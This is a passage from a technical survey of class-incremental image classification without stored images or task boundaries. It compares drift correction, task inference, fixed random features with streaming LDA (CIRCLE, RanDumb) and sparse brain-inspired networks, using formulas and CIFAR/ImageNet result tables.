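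This reached 57.9% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, against 53.3% for AdaGauss and 52.6% for ADC under the same training recipe. It is the highest score here for a drift-correcting method, but it isn't comparable with the scores in the table above because the training recipe differs. LwF scored 49.2% with Honda's recipe and 31.9% in the table, so the recipe alone can raise accuracy more than most of the methods do.

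The learner stores only the positions of the chosen new images and the settings of their random crops and flips, not old images or an image generator. The altered images look like new-task pictures covered in visible noise, so they are unlikely to reveal what an old training image looked like. The method is probably acceptable to someone who bans replay to protect privacy.

A ban on all replay would rule out Honda's method, because the network trains on generated images that stand in for old classes. ADC would still be allowed, because it uses its altered images only to measure drift. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, Honda's method scored 62.9% with pseudo-replay and 60.5% with drift correction alone, so following the stricter rule would lower its score on that test by about 2.4 points.

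The feature vectors that PASS and DPR sample around old prototypes are a harder case. They are also generated examples in a sense, but they contain no information beyond the stored means and covariances, which the rules allow. A classifier can also use those statistics directly, without sampling, as AdaGauss does. It seems reasonable to permit the sampled vectors as long as a paper states clearly that its classifier trains on synthetic features.

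### Inferring the task instead

The other route follows from the product described earlier, in which the probability of a class is its probability within its task times the probability of the task. Each task gets its own protected part of the network, which nearly eliminates forgetting within the task. The learner must then use out-of-distribution detection to choose which part to rely on, judging whether an image resembles the data that each part was trained on.

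DCNet (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning*) learns a mask for each task that marks the units important to that task. Later tasks can use those units but cannot change them. At test time, DCNet picks the class with the highest probability across all tasks.

The parts never train together, so a probability of 90% from one may not mean the same as 90% from another. To address this, DCNet gives every class a fixed target direction at right angles to all the others, and adjusts its training so that later classes cluster as tightly around their targets as earlier ones did. Without pretraining or stored images, it scored 65.4% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks and 58.4% split into twenty. In the same paper, DER scored 64.5% on the ten-task split with 2,000 stored images.

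DCNet's predecessor, HAT+CSI, combines masks with out-of-distribution detection and scored 63.3%, so it already had most of DCNet's lead over drift correction. Longer training probably explains part of the lead too, since DCNet makes 700 passes through each task's data, compared with 100 for DPR and 200 for BiCyc.

Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether task inference needs stored images when the network is pretrained. For each task, their method, BUILD, adds a small module and a head to a frozen transformer and trains them only on that task's data. It applies the out-of-distribution detection score after training. BUILD scored 73.5% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, 69.0% on CIFAR-100 split into twenty, and 89.9% on CIFAR-10 split into five. The best versions of MORE, a similar method that stores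 old images, scored 71.8%, 70.3% and 90.2%, so the stored images made little difference.

BUILD's figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from 16 ways of calculating the detection score, all compared on the test images. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the 16 versions ranged from 57.0% to 73.5% and averaged 67.8%. Anyone using the method without test labels would have to pick one version in advance.

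### What breaks without a boundary

The steps that depend on boundaries are these:

| Step | When it must happen | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing a copy of the extractor | Before the first update on new classes | The copy has already drifted away from the stored prototypes |
| Computing prototypes and covariances | After the last update, with the task's images still available | The statistics mix features from different versions of the network |
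| Fitting the drift map | After the last update, on the whole task's data | The target keeps moving, and the data may cover too few classes |
| Retraining the head and choosing DPR's protected directions | After the drift correction | The next task protects an outdated set of decisions |
| Choosing images for pseudo-replay | At the start, with all the new images in hand | The best candidates may not have arrived yet |
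| Assigning a mask, module or head | Throughout training | The learner doesn't know which part of the network to train |

A late copy is a problem because fine-tuning damages old classes within its first few updates. If a tenth of the drift happens before the learner takes the copy, the map cannot correct that tenth. A running mean also lags behind the drift. If a class's features move a distance d at a steady speed while its images arrive at an even rate, the mean of all the recorded features ends up d/2 behind the true mean. Giving recent images more weight shortens the lag but makes the mean noisier.

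The drift map seems the easiest part to train without a task boundary. BiCyc trains its map throughout the task, then fine-tunes it for 30 passes once the extractor has stopped changing. Skipping the fine-tuning lowered accuracy only from 50.6% to 49.9% with ten tasks, though the drop was 2.6 points with twenty. Even without this step, BiCyc still needs to freeze the old extractor at the right moment.

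A learner could avoid that requirement by taking a copy every thousand updates and fitting a map from each copy to the next. Each map would have less drift to correct, but there would be more maps, and errors would carry over from each one to the next. Drift-correcting methods already lose much of their accuracy on long streams, so the extra maps could lower accuracy overall.

*Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) estimates drift from unlabelled test images as they arrive. Unlike new training images, these can include old classes. A correction like this could be applied before a task ends, but it would still need some record of the old features for comparison.

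Task-specific modules are much harder to adapt to training without task boundaries, because task identity determines which weights each training image may change. Giving every class its own module would require 100 modules for CIFAR-100. A softmax over one class also always gives a probability of 1, so DCNet's comparison of probabilities would be useless unless it was trained with rotated copies of the images as extra classes.

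### Can the learner find the boundaries itself?

On a standard stream of disjoint classes, a learner can easily detect task boundaries from the labels. It keeps a list of the labels it has seen and checks each batch against the list before updating the network. The first new label marks a boundary, and a copy of the network saved then is identical to the one the standard algorithm would save. If a task has 5,000 images from ten equally common new classes in random order, all ten labels appear within about 29 images on average. The learner can therefore treat any other new labels in the next few hundred images as part of the same task.

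This settles when to take the copy, but not what to do with the finished task. By the time a new label arrives, a single-pass learner no longer has the images it needs to compute exact prototypes or fit the drift map. A learner that makes many passes could collect images until a new label appears and then train on all of them. It would store only the current task's images, but it would always be one task behind.

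A few early images of a class can make the simple rule fail. In the i-Blurry design described earlier, with ten tasks and ten images of each blurry class in every task but its own, every blurry class appears by the end of the first task. But counting labels still works. If all the classes are blurry, a window of 500 images contains about 41 from each class in the current main group and about one from each of the others. A learner that watches for jumps in these counts could find the boundaries without being told.

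The plateau detector of Aljundi and colleagues uses another signal, the loss. They did not test the detector on class-incremental learning, so it is unclear how well it would time the steps of a drift-correcting method.

False alarms should harm such a method less than missed boundaries. A false alarm in the middle of a task adds a map between two similar networks, and that map will be close to the identity. A missed boundary leaves the old prototypes uncorrected while the features change. For methods that use masks or modules, false alarms are serious too, because they split one class's images between two parts of the network, which then compete for that class at test time.

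The ban on boundaries therefore matters most when classes arrive one at a time or overlap continuously. When classes arrive one at a time, the boundaries are obvious, but the learner has little data at each one. One CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, too few to determine a linear map between sets of 512 features, and the similarity of the images makes the shortage worse. DPR's calculation assumes that features did not move in the directions it cannot estimate.

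When classes overlap continuously, as in Gaussian-scheduled CIFAR-100, there may be no task boundary. A class's first images arrive well before the class is most frequent, while the network is still learning neighbouring classes. Wang and colleagues leave blurry boundaries to future work. On such a stream, a drift-correcting learner would have to update its prototypes continuously while its feature extractor keeps changing.

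## How far can fixed features and running class statistics go?

CIRCLE, a classifier that combines untrained random features with running class statistics, reaches 45.3% on CIFAR-100 whether the classes arrive in ten tasks or one at a time. Fitting it to all the data at once would produce the same classifier, so learning in sequence doesn't reduce its accuracy. The best methods that keep training their features do better than CIRCLE with ten tasks but far worse with fifty. An ordinary network trained on all hundred classes together reaches about 74%, and better statistics alone are unlikely to close that gap because CIRCLE's random features are too weak.

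### Three classifiers that need only sums

Let z = φ(x) be the features of an image, with φ fixed from the start. The nearest-class-mean rule described earlier needs only a count $n_c$ and a sum of features $T_c$ for each class, which give the mean $\mu_c$. Expanding the squared distance from z to $\mu_c$ and dropping the term that is the same for every class turns the rule into a linear score:

$$s_c(z) = z^\top\mu_c - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

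This rule treats every direction in the feature space alike. If pictures of all classes vary a lot in brightness, a bright picture of a cat may land closer to the mean of some brighter class than to the cat mean. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) corrects for this by giving less weight to differences along directions in which images of the same class vary widely. Data-mining researchers had used it on simpler data before Hayes and Kanan (2019) applied it to the features of deep networks in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*. CIRCLE's version keeps one matrix M alongside the counts and sums. Each labelled image (z, y) adds 1 to the count of class y, z to that class's sum, and $zz^\top$ to M.

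After N images, the covariance around the class means, pooled over all classes, is

$$\Sigma = \frac1N\Big(M - \sum_c \frac{T_cT_c^\top}{n_c}\Big)$$

and the score of class c is

$$s_c(z) = z^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}\mu_c + \log\frac{n_c}{N}, \qquad \Sigma_\lambda = \Sigma + \lambda I$$

The small constant λ makes the matrix invertible. With equal class sizes, SLDA is the nearest-class-mean rule applied to features multiplied by $\Sigma_\lambda^{-1/2}$, which evens out their spread in all directions.

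Ridge regression instead fits a linear map from features to a target vector y, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and penalises large weights:

$$A = \lambda I + \sum_i z_iz_i^\top, \qquad B = \sum_i z_iy_i^\top, \qquad W = A^{-1}B$$

A is M plus a constant on the diagonal, and column c of B is the class sum $T_c$. Ridge regression and SLDA can therefore work from the same stored sums and differ only in the formula they apply at the end. The recursive form of ridge regression keeps $P = A^{-1}$ up to date, so the learner never has to invert a large matrix:

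$$P \leftarrow P - \frac{Pzz^\top P}{1+z^\top Pz}, \qquad W \leftarrow W + Pz\,(y - W^\top z)^\top$$

The second update uses the new P, and the bracket contains the prediction error on the new image. When a new class appears, W gains a column of zeros, which is exact because the target for that class was 0 on every earlier image.

### Why the order makes no difference

Let s(x, y) stand for everything that one labelled image adds to the counts and sums. After N images, the learner holds

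$$S = \sum_{i=1}^N s(x_i,y_i)$$

S is computed by addition, so the same images give the same S in any order. The classifier depends only on S and λ, so fitting to all the data at once, which computes the same S, gives the same classifier. The recursive ridge updates reproduce $A^{-1}$ and $A^{-1}B$ exactly at each step, apart from rounding, so the result applies to them too.

The proof requires φ to stay the same throughout, so it fails as soon as features drift.

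Suppose a fixed extractor gives two cat pictures the features (0, 1) and (4, 5), and two dog pictures the features (2, 1) and (6, 5). The table shows the top-left, off-diagonal and bottom-right entries of M as the pictures arrive in two different orders.

| Images seen | First order | M | Second order | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | Dog (6, 5) | 36, 30, 25 |
| 2 | Cat (4, 5) | 16, 20, 26 | Cat (4, 5) | 52, 50, 50 |
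| 3 | Dog (2, 1) | 20, 22, 27 | Dog (2, 1) | 56, 52, 51 |
| 4 | Dog (6, 5) | 56, 52, 52 | Cat (0, 1) | 56, 52, 52 |

Both orders also end with class sums of (4, 6) for cats and (8, 6) for dogs. The means are (2, 3) and (4, 3), and every entry of Σ is 4.

In the same example, using the covariance corrects the nearest-class-mean rule's mistakes. The cat at (4, 5) is 2.8 from the cat mean but 2.0 from the dog mean, so the nearest-class-mean rule labels it a dog. It also labels the dog at (2, 1) a cat. Both classes spread widely along the diagonal, so a difference in that direction is weak evidence of class, and SLDA with λ = 1 gives it less weight. SLDA labels all four pictures correctly. Its scores for the cat at (4, 5) are 2.06 for cat and 1.39 for dog, leaving out the class-size term, which is equal for both.

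Hayes and Kanan's published version of SLDA lacks this property. It updates the covariance directly, and they note that the covariance is sensitive to the order of the classes. It scales each image's contribution by t/(t + 1), where t counts all the images so far. If the first image of each class adds nothing, the four pictures give a covariance with every entry equal to 5.0 in the first order and 5.7 in the second, instead of 4. Replacing t in that factor with the number of earlier images of the same class makes the update exact. With hundreds of images per class, the difference is small.

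### One model for each class

A learner can also avoid forgetting by training a separate model for each class on that class's images alone. Training on later classes then can't overwrite earlier ones. At test time, the learner compares the models to classify each image.

The generative classifier of van de Ven and colleagues uses a variational autoencoder for each class. This is a pair of small networks: an encoder that compresses an input into a short code u, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. Together they define a probability distribution over inputs. The classifier picks the class whose model gives the test features the highest likelihood, which it estimates from S random codes:

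$$p(z \mid c) \approx \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S \frac{p_c(z \mid u_s)\,p(u_s)}{q_c(u_s \mid z)}, \qquad u_s \sim q_c(u \mid z)$$

Here $p_c$ comes from the decoder for class c, $q_c$ from its encoder, and p(u) is a standard normal distribution.

On CIFAR-100, the generative classifier reached 46.83% over ten seeds, compared with 49.78% for joint training. Van de Ven and colleagues also tested a method that replayed features from a generative model, and it scored 25.81%. Comparing generative models at test time therefore worked much better than using one to generate training data. The generative classifier uses no replay and needs no task boundaries.

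Its closeness to joint training is less impressive because both used the same frozen layers, pretrained on CIFAR-10, and 49.78% is low for joint training. Each class model also trained for 500 batches of 256 images, or about 256 passes over the class's 500 images, so a deployed learner would have to store those images during training. Prediction is computationally heavy too, taking a million decoder evaluations per image with 10,000 codes per class and a hundred classes.

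Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Prediction Error-Based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning*, replaced the generative models with something much easier to train:

1. Create a teacher network h with random weights and freeze it.
2. Give each class c a small student network $g_c$, and train it to reproduce the teacher's outputs on that class's images by minimising $\lVert g_c(x)-h(x)\rVert^2$.
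3. Assign a test image to the class whose student has the smallest error.

The teacher's outputs are arbitrary, but a student trained to match them on images of cats reproduces them fairly well on a new cat and less well on a truck, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is. For a suitable random teacher, the expected error is at least as large as the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model whose predictions are more certain near its training data.

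In a single pass, with ten seeds, prediction error-based classification reached 58.9% on CIFAR-10 and 26.5% on CIFAR-100. These scores don't depend on how the classes are divided into tasks. The method beat every other replay-free method that Zając and colleagues tested, and most methods that stored 500 images, although the replay method X-DER reached 28.6% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

Using a separate student for each class makes predictions sensitive to class imbalance, a problem that class means largely avoid. A student trained on more images makes smaller errors on all inputs, so its class is predicted too often. Doubling the images of one CIFAR-10 class and halving those of another lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 29.0%. Equalising the number of training steps per class brought it back to 55.8%.

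### Random features on raw pixels

RanDumb, the method of Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, dispenses with trained networks entirely. It treats the image as a plain list of pixel values x, multiplies it by random vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$ and takes cosines and sines:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\big[\cos(\omega_1^\top x),\,\sin(\omega_1^\top x),\,\dots,\,\cos(\omega_D^\top x),\,\sin(\omega_D^\top x)\big]$$

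The dot product of two such vectors approximates a standard measure of similarity between images, $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$. RanDumb then classifies with class means and a shared covariance, as SLDA does. Except in the last row, the table gives final accuracy after a single pass. RanDumb's score comes from Prabhu and colleagues, and the other scores come from Zając and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
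|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean on pixels | 27.7 | 10.0 |
| SLDA on pixels | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| A variational autoencoder for each class | 42.7 | 19.7 |
| Prediction error-based classification | 58.9 | 26.5 |
| RanDumb | 55.6 | 28.6 |
| Joint training, one pass | 74.2 | 34.9 |
| Joint training, 50 passes | 93.3 | 73.7 |

RanDumb's two components, random features and a shared covariance, depend on each other. In Prabhu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, class means on raw pixels scored 10.4%. Adding only the random features raised this to 12.0% and adding only the covariance raised it to 19.0%, but adding both raised it to 28.6%. The random features apparently contain much more class information than the means can use without the covariance.

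### How CIRCLE builds its features

RanDumb ignores the layout of an image, since shuffling the pixels in the same way for every picture would leave its accuracy essentially unchanged. CIRCLE, the method of Jučas and Pan, keeps the layout. Its extractor uses reservoirs, recurrent networks with fixed random weights that process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. It works as follows:

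1. A few random convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of local features.
2. CIRCLE divides the grid into patches, and reservoirs scan them from left to right, right to left, top to bottom and bottom to top.
3. It takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the results across the image, and a random projection reduces these to 1,100 numbers.
4. Eight extractors with different random weights together supply 8,800 features to one SLDA head.
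5. Eight such groups, with 64 extractors in all, each produce class probabilities, and CIRCLE averages them.

No image changes an extractor's weights. But Jučas and Pan chose settings such as the patch sizes using validation images from all hundred classes, so the design depends partly on the whole stream.

### CIRCLE against methods that train their features

The table compares final accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over five seeds, as the number of tasks grows. None of the methods used pretraining or stored images. ACIL, DS-AL and FeCAM train a network on the first task and then freeze it. ACIL and DS-AL use ridge regression on the frozen features, while FeCAM keeps a separate covariance for each class.

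| Method | Features | 10 tasks (%) | 20 tasks (%) | 50 tasks (%) | 100 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCLE | Random, never trained | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| EFC++ | Trained throughout | 52.7 | 42.1 | 27.0 | 16.4 |
| AdaGauss | Trained throughout | 46.6 | 40.8 | 15.6 | 6.9 |
| LwF | Trained throughout | 28.9 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| DS-AL | Frozen after first task | 41.8 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 15.0 |
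| ACIL | Frozen after first task | 40.7 | 33.2 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| FeCAM | Frozen after first task | 33.1 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 13.9 |

CIRCLE's scores differ by no more than a hundredth of a point, as the proof implies. By the same reasoning, it should also finish at 45.3% on a stream of the same images with gradual or blurry transitions.

As the number of tasks grows, methods that train throughout have more task changes to correct for, and LwF ends at chance accuracy. Methods that freeze early have less to learn from, because their first task shrinks from ten classes to one. Even with ten tasks, random reservoir features worked better than a network trained on the first ten classes and then frozen.

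The results were less favourable to CIRCLE on the other datasets. On Tiny ImageNet it scored 30.8% regardless of the number of tasks, while EFC++ scored 39.5% with ten tasks, 35.2% with twenty and 24.4% with fifty. On 100 ImageNet classes, EFC++ was still about a percentage point ahead with twenty tasks. CIRCLE was clearly ahead on all three datasets with fifty or more tasks.

Jučas and Pan also ran two seeds on the full ImageNet dataset, with the thousand classes split into 500 tasks. CIRCLE led at every point in the stream. Accuracy on the first task fell to zero after roughly 30 tasks for EFC++ and 75 for AdaGauss. Neither method finished the stream, because the researchers stopped EFC++ after nearly five days and AdaGauss failed numerically after about 110 tasks.

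The comparison has three limitations. First, all five seeds used the same class split, which does not affect CIRCLE's final accuracy but could affect the other methods'. CIRCLE's three-point lead over EFC++ at twenty tasks is therefore less certain than the small error bars suggest. Second, at a hundred tasks, each task has only one class, so the part of the loss that trains EFC++ and AdaGauss to separate classes is always zero. Their collapse therefore overstates the damage from drift, and the fifty-task results, which avoid this problem, are better evidence. Third, the comparison leaves out methods that infer the task. One of these, DCNet, reached 58.4% with twenty tasks, as reported earlier, which is well above CIRCLE's score, although DCNet needs task boundaries.

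CIRCLE used less information than the competing methods in this table because it isn't given task boundaries. It also trained much faster. Training on CIFAR-100 with twenty tasks took two minutes on one GPU, compared with 98 minutes for EFC++ and 120 for AdaGauss.

### Which parts of CIRCLE matter

Jučas and Pan replaced the extractor and the head in turn, tuning each variant separately. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-100 in twenty tasks:

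| Extractor, with SLDA heads | Accuracy (%) | Head, on CIRCLE's features | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCLE's reservoirs | 45.3 | SLDA | 45.3 |
| Random ResNet-18 | 31.0 | Separate covariances, FeCAM's rule | 39.4 |
| Random VGG-13 | 28.3 | Ridge regression | 37.8 |
| Scattering transform | 22.9 | Separate covariances, quadratic rule | 37.6 |
| Random convolutions and a simple reservoir | 17.4 | Variances only, no correlations | 15.9 |
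| Simple reservoir over patches | 13.6 | Nearest class mean | 15.0 |

The ResNet-18 and VGG-13 are standard convolutional networks with random weights, and the scattering transform is a set of fixed filters from wavelet theory. CIRCLE's reservoirs scored more than three times as high as the simple reservoir over patches, so being random and fixed is evidently not enough.

The choice of head matters about as much. Class means alone scored 15.0%, and adding each feature's variance raised that only to 15.9%. Nearly all of SLDA's advantage therefore comes from accounting for correlations between features. Many random features respond to the same thing, such as overall brightness, and without a correction the classifier counts that evidence hundreds of times.

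With only 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, a covariance matrix shared by all classes is a better choice than a separate one for each. A covariance matrix for 8,800 features has about 39 million distinct entries, and the 500 images of one class can vary around their mean in at most 499 directions. Pooling all 50,000 images provides enough data to estimate the spread in all 8,800 directions. The shared matrix assumes that every class spreads in the same way, so separate matrices could describe the data better if each class had enough images.

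Ridge regression scored 7.5 points below SLDA, although both can use the same sums. The difference must come from the final formula and its tuning, not from what each head stores about the old classes.

Averaging over several heads also contributed a lot. With one head instead of eight, average incremental accuracy fell from 56.0% to 46.6%. The reason is that different random extractors make partly different errors. If k independent heads each use m extractors, the expected squared error of their averaged probabilities is

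$$\text{error} = B_m + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{k}$$

where $B_m$ is the squared bias that all the heads share and $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between them. Larger groups should lower the bias, but a fixed number of extractors then leaves fewer heads to average over. With 16 extractors, four groups of four beat both a single group of 16 and 16 separate heads.

The number of features alone does not explain CIRCLE's lead. Widening EFC++ from 512 features to 1,024 left its final accuracy at about 42%.

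### The price of fixed features

The clearest drawback is lower accuracy. In 2023, Zając and colleagues reached 73.7% on CIFAR-100 with 50 passes of joint training from scratch, 28 points more than CIRCLE. The gap comes from the limits of what random features with a linear head can express. None of it is forgetting, in the sense of accuracy lost through sequential training, because CIRCLE would score the same if it received all the data at once.

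Fixed features also never improve with experience. After 99 classes, CIRCLE extracts the same 8,800 numbers per head from a picture as it did before the first. SLDA is a partial exception. It uses earlier classes to estimate a covariance that describes how images vary within a class, and a new class benefits from that estimate immediately. But the covariance can only reweight and combine the fixed features, so it cannot recover a distinction they have lost.

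CIRCLE needs far more memory than its learnable parameters take up. Jučas and Pan count 7.04 million of these parameters, which is eight heads times 100 classes times 8,800 features, but this leaves out the separate matrix M that each head needs. At four bytes per number, the eight matrices take about 2.5 gigabytes, 16 times the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. Storing each symmetric pair of entries only once would halve this. RanDumb's single matrix for 25,000 features is about as large as CIRCLE's eight together.

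A learner like this makes sense where privacy rules forbid keeping images, but on a small device, keeping every picture would take less memory. Using 1,000 features shrinks RanDumb's matrix to four megabytes but lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.0 points to 21.6%. CIRCLE also has to run all 64 extractors for every prediction, which may make it slow when images arrive one at a time.

### Are random features better than learned ones?

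Prabhu and colleagues built RanDumb to test whether training a network during the stream produces useful features. They did not propose it for practical use. RanDumb beat a method that uses a separate variational autoencoder for each class by 8.9 points on CIFAR-100, and it beat most single-pass methods that keep a small store of images. They conclude that current methods fail to learn good features in this setting.

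The comparison with autoencoders does not isolate the effect of the features, though, because the two methods also classify differently. The shared covariance alone added more than eight points on raw pixels. A cleaner test would put the same SLDA head on features learned in a single pass.

Prabhu and colleagues also argue that the benchmarks are too restrictive, since RanDumb reaches 87% of the accuracy of joint training. That figure is relative to single-pass joint training, which they put at 33.0% accuracy. RanDumb reaches only 39% of the 73.7% accuracy that a network achieves in 50 passes. A single pass over 500 images per class is too little for a network to learn good features, even when all the classes arrive mixed together. The result is therefore a fair criticism of single-pass CIFAR-100 as a test of feature learning, but weak evidence about learning over longer periods. Prabhu and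 colleagues limit their claim to single-pass learning with few or no stored images.

*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) recommends freezing the feature extractor in any continual-learning system with ample capacity. It reports 45.2% on CIFAR-10 with random pixel features, against 37.6% with features from a trained convolutional network. It argues partly that random projections roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so learned features are no better than random ones.

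Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to class. Class means on pixels score 10%, and a projection that preserved those distances perfectly would do no better with the same rule. The results for EFC++ also contradict the broad recommendation. With ten tasks and many passes, its trained features beat CIRCLE's random ones by seven points, even after the damage from drift. Whether to freeze features seems to depend on how much the learner can gain from each task and how often the tasks change.

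### Does this count as continual learning?

SLDA counts as class-incremental learning under the usual definition, which doesn't require the features to change. *Episodic looking* (2026) describes a frozen encoder with a small trainable model on top as a simple form of parameter isolation, an established family of continual-learning methods that protect old knowledge by preventing new training from changing some of the weights. SLDA can also learn from one image and be tested immediately afterwards, which many deep networks cannot do.

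The objection to fixed features is that they avoid the hard part of the problem. Forgetting matters because networks gain so much from adjusting their features, and a method that never adjusts them avoids this kind of forgetting by giving up that gain. Van de Ven and colleagues make a similar point about task-incremental learning, where using a separate network for each task already prevents all forgetting. They argue that the real challenge there is to share knowledge across tasks and use it to learn new ones better. Zając and colleagues list the same limitation for their own method, which prevents forgetting by keeping classes apart and therefore can't use what it learns about one class to help with another.

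Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. For someone who needs a classifier that learns without replay or task boundaries, final accuracy is the right measure, and by that measure CIRCLE is a serious method, particularly for long streams. For someone who wants to know whether a network can keep improving its features without losing old classes, CIRCLE is better used as a baseline. If a more complicated method scores below 45.3% on CIFAR-100 from a cold start, its results do not yet justify training the features.

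Final accuracy can't answer the second question. A more direct test would be to teach the learner a new class from ten images, once early in the stream and once near the end, and compare how well it separates that class from the same few others each time. A learner whose features improve with experience should do better the second time. SLDA should improve a little until its covariance stabilizes, then stop improving.

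## Can sparse, brain-inspired networks learn without being told about tasks?

Sparse networks can learn classes in sequence without stored images or task boundaries. Of the sparse networks covered here that never use boundaries, the FlyModel is the most accurate, reaching 58% on CIFAR-100 split into fifty tasks. However, it classifies features from a pretrained network and works much like the class-mean methods in the previous section.

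Sparse networks are inspired by the brain, where only a small share of neurons fire at once. If each image activates only a few units in a wide layer, and training changes only those units' weights, then learning about trucks should preserve most of what the network learned about cats.

### How much do two sparse codes overlap?

Suppose each image activates a random set of k units out of n. Each unit in the first image's set has a k/n chance of being in the second image's set, so the expected overlap is

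$$k \times \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

| Network | Units (n) | Active per image (k) | Expected overlap | Share of each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer, half active | 1,000 | 500 | 250 units | 50% |
| Fruit fly's odour circuit | 2,000 | 100 | 5 units | 5% |
| FlyModel on CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 200 | 2 units | 1% |
| Sparse distributed memory, small | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 units | 1% |
| Sparse distributed memory, large | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 units | 0.1% |

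If each image activates a random 10 of 1,000 units, two images share no active units about 90% of the time. When they share none, updating the output weights for one image cannot change the scores for the other.

Over a whole task, however, random codes would give little protection. The chance that none of N images activates a particular unit is $(1-k/n)^N$. Even in the large network, fewer than one unit in 10,000 would stay inactive through all 10,000 images of one CIFAR-10 task. Sparsity can therefore protect old classes only if images of the same class keep activating the same few units.

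Similar images share more active units, even when they belong to different classes. *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2021) gives an approximate formula for random dense connections. If k of n units are active for each input, two inputs with cosine similarity s share about $(k/n)^{1-s}$ of their active units. With 1% of units active, the overlap is 1% for unrelated inputs, 10% at a similarity of 0.5 and 40% at 0.8. Images of cats and dogs could therefore interfere with each other a good deal.

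### The FlyModel

Shen and colleagues based the FlyModel on the circuit that fruit flies use to associate odours with rewards and punishments. About 50 types of input neuron feed some 2,000 Kenyon cells, and an inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5%. For CIFAR-100, the FlyModel works as follows:

1. A frozen ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, turns the image into 512 features.
2. Each of 20,000 units adds up 64 randomly chosen features. These connections never change.
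3. The 200 most active units keep their values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the rest go to zero.
4. The connections from the active units to the correct class's output get stronger. All other weights stay the same.

If $\phi_i(x)$ is the activity of unit i and β is the learning rate, the last step is

$$w_{ic} \leftarrow \min\big(1,\; w_{ic}+\beta\,\phi_i(x)\big) \quad \text{for the correct class } c \text{ only}$$

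The full rule also includes a slow decay of all weights, but this decay is set to zero in the experiments. The update needs an image and its label but no task boundary, and the model learns in a single pass over the data.

The last step handles the overlap between classes that remains despite sparsity. When a dog picture activates units that cat pictures also activate, the model strengthens those units' connections to the dog output without weakening their connections to the cat output. Ordinary training would weaken the cat connections and so lower the cat score.

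Shen and colleagues prove that each class's weights converge to a multiple of that class's mean activity. This is easy to see without the decay and the cap. After $n_c$ images of class c, the weights are

$$w_c = \beta\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\phi(x_i) = \beta\,n_c\,\mu_c$$

The cap makes the match approximate. With the learning rate of 0.2 used for CIFAR-100, a fully active unit reaches the cap after five images. But the increments are never negative, so the order of the images does not affect the final weights. As with class means on a frozen network, any drop in accuracy on old classes comes from competition with new ones.

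Unlike the nearest-class-mean rule, it scores an image by $w_c\cdot\phi(x)$ with no correction for the length of the mean, and each class's weights grow with its number of images. A class with twice as many images as the others could be predicted too often, so a stream with unequal classes would probably require dividing the weights by the class counts.

On CIFAR-100, split into 25 tasks of four classes each, the FlyModel finished with 41% accuracy, at least 15 points above EWC and two replay methods and 13 points below joint training on the same features. On MNIST-20, which combines ten handwritten digits with ten items of clothing, it finished with 75%, 11 points below joint training. After the FlyModel learned a task, its accuracy on that task fell by an average of 7 points, compared with 27 for EWC.

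Sparsity alone was not enough. When Shen and colleagues kept the sparse code but trained the output layer in the ordinary way, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 41% to 21%. Removing the sparsity was even worse on MNIST-20, where the two dense versions averaged 7% and guessing would give 5%. The cap may explain part of that failure. At the learning rate used for MNIST-20, a unit with an average activity of 0.5 reaches the cap after 200 images, so nearly every weight in a dense layer could end at the same value.

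### A sparse network that keeps training

The FlyModel's random connections are not trained, but Bricken, Davies and colleagues trained both layers of a sparse network in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023). Sparse distributed memory is a 1988 model of how the brain might store patterns. Each neuron has an address. The model adds a new pattern to the neurons with nearby addresses, and a query reads from the neurons near it. In their network, SDMLP, each hidden unit's incoming weights act as its address and its outgoing weights as its contents.

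The Top-K rule keeps only the k most active units. It also subtracts the activity of the next unit down, I, from every unit:

$$a_i^* = \max(0,\; a_i - I)$$

If four units have activities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and k is 2, the rule subtracts 0.6 and leaves 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. Backpropagation then changes only the weights of the two active units.

Competition of this kind tends to produce dead units. A unit that starts far from all the data never wins, so it never trains, and the remaining units have to store everything. SDMLP avoids this by starting with every unit active and lowering k gradually. For example, if k fell steadily from 1,000 to 10 over 100 passes, it would be 505 halfway through. This schedule is modeled on the neurotransmitter GABA, which excites young neurons before it starts to inhibit them.

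The network also scales inputs and incoming weights to length 1 and has no bias terms, so no unit can win just because its weights are large. Its weights cannot be negative, since the corresponding connections in the brain are excitatory. Training uses plain gradient descent because optimisers that average past gradients handle long runs of zero gradients badly. In a small simulation, RMSProp multiplied the first gradient after such a run by about 50 and Adam by about 5.

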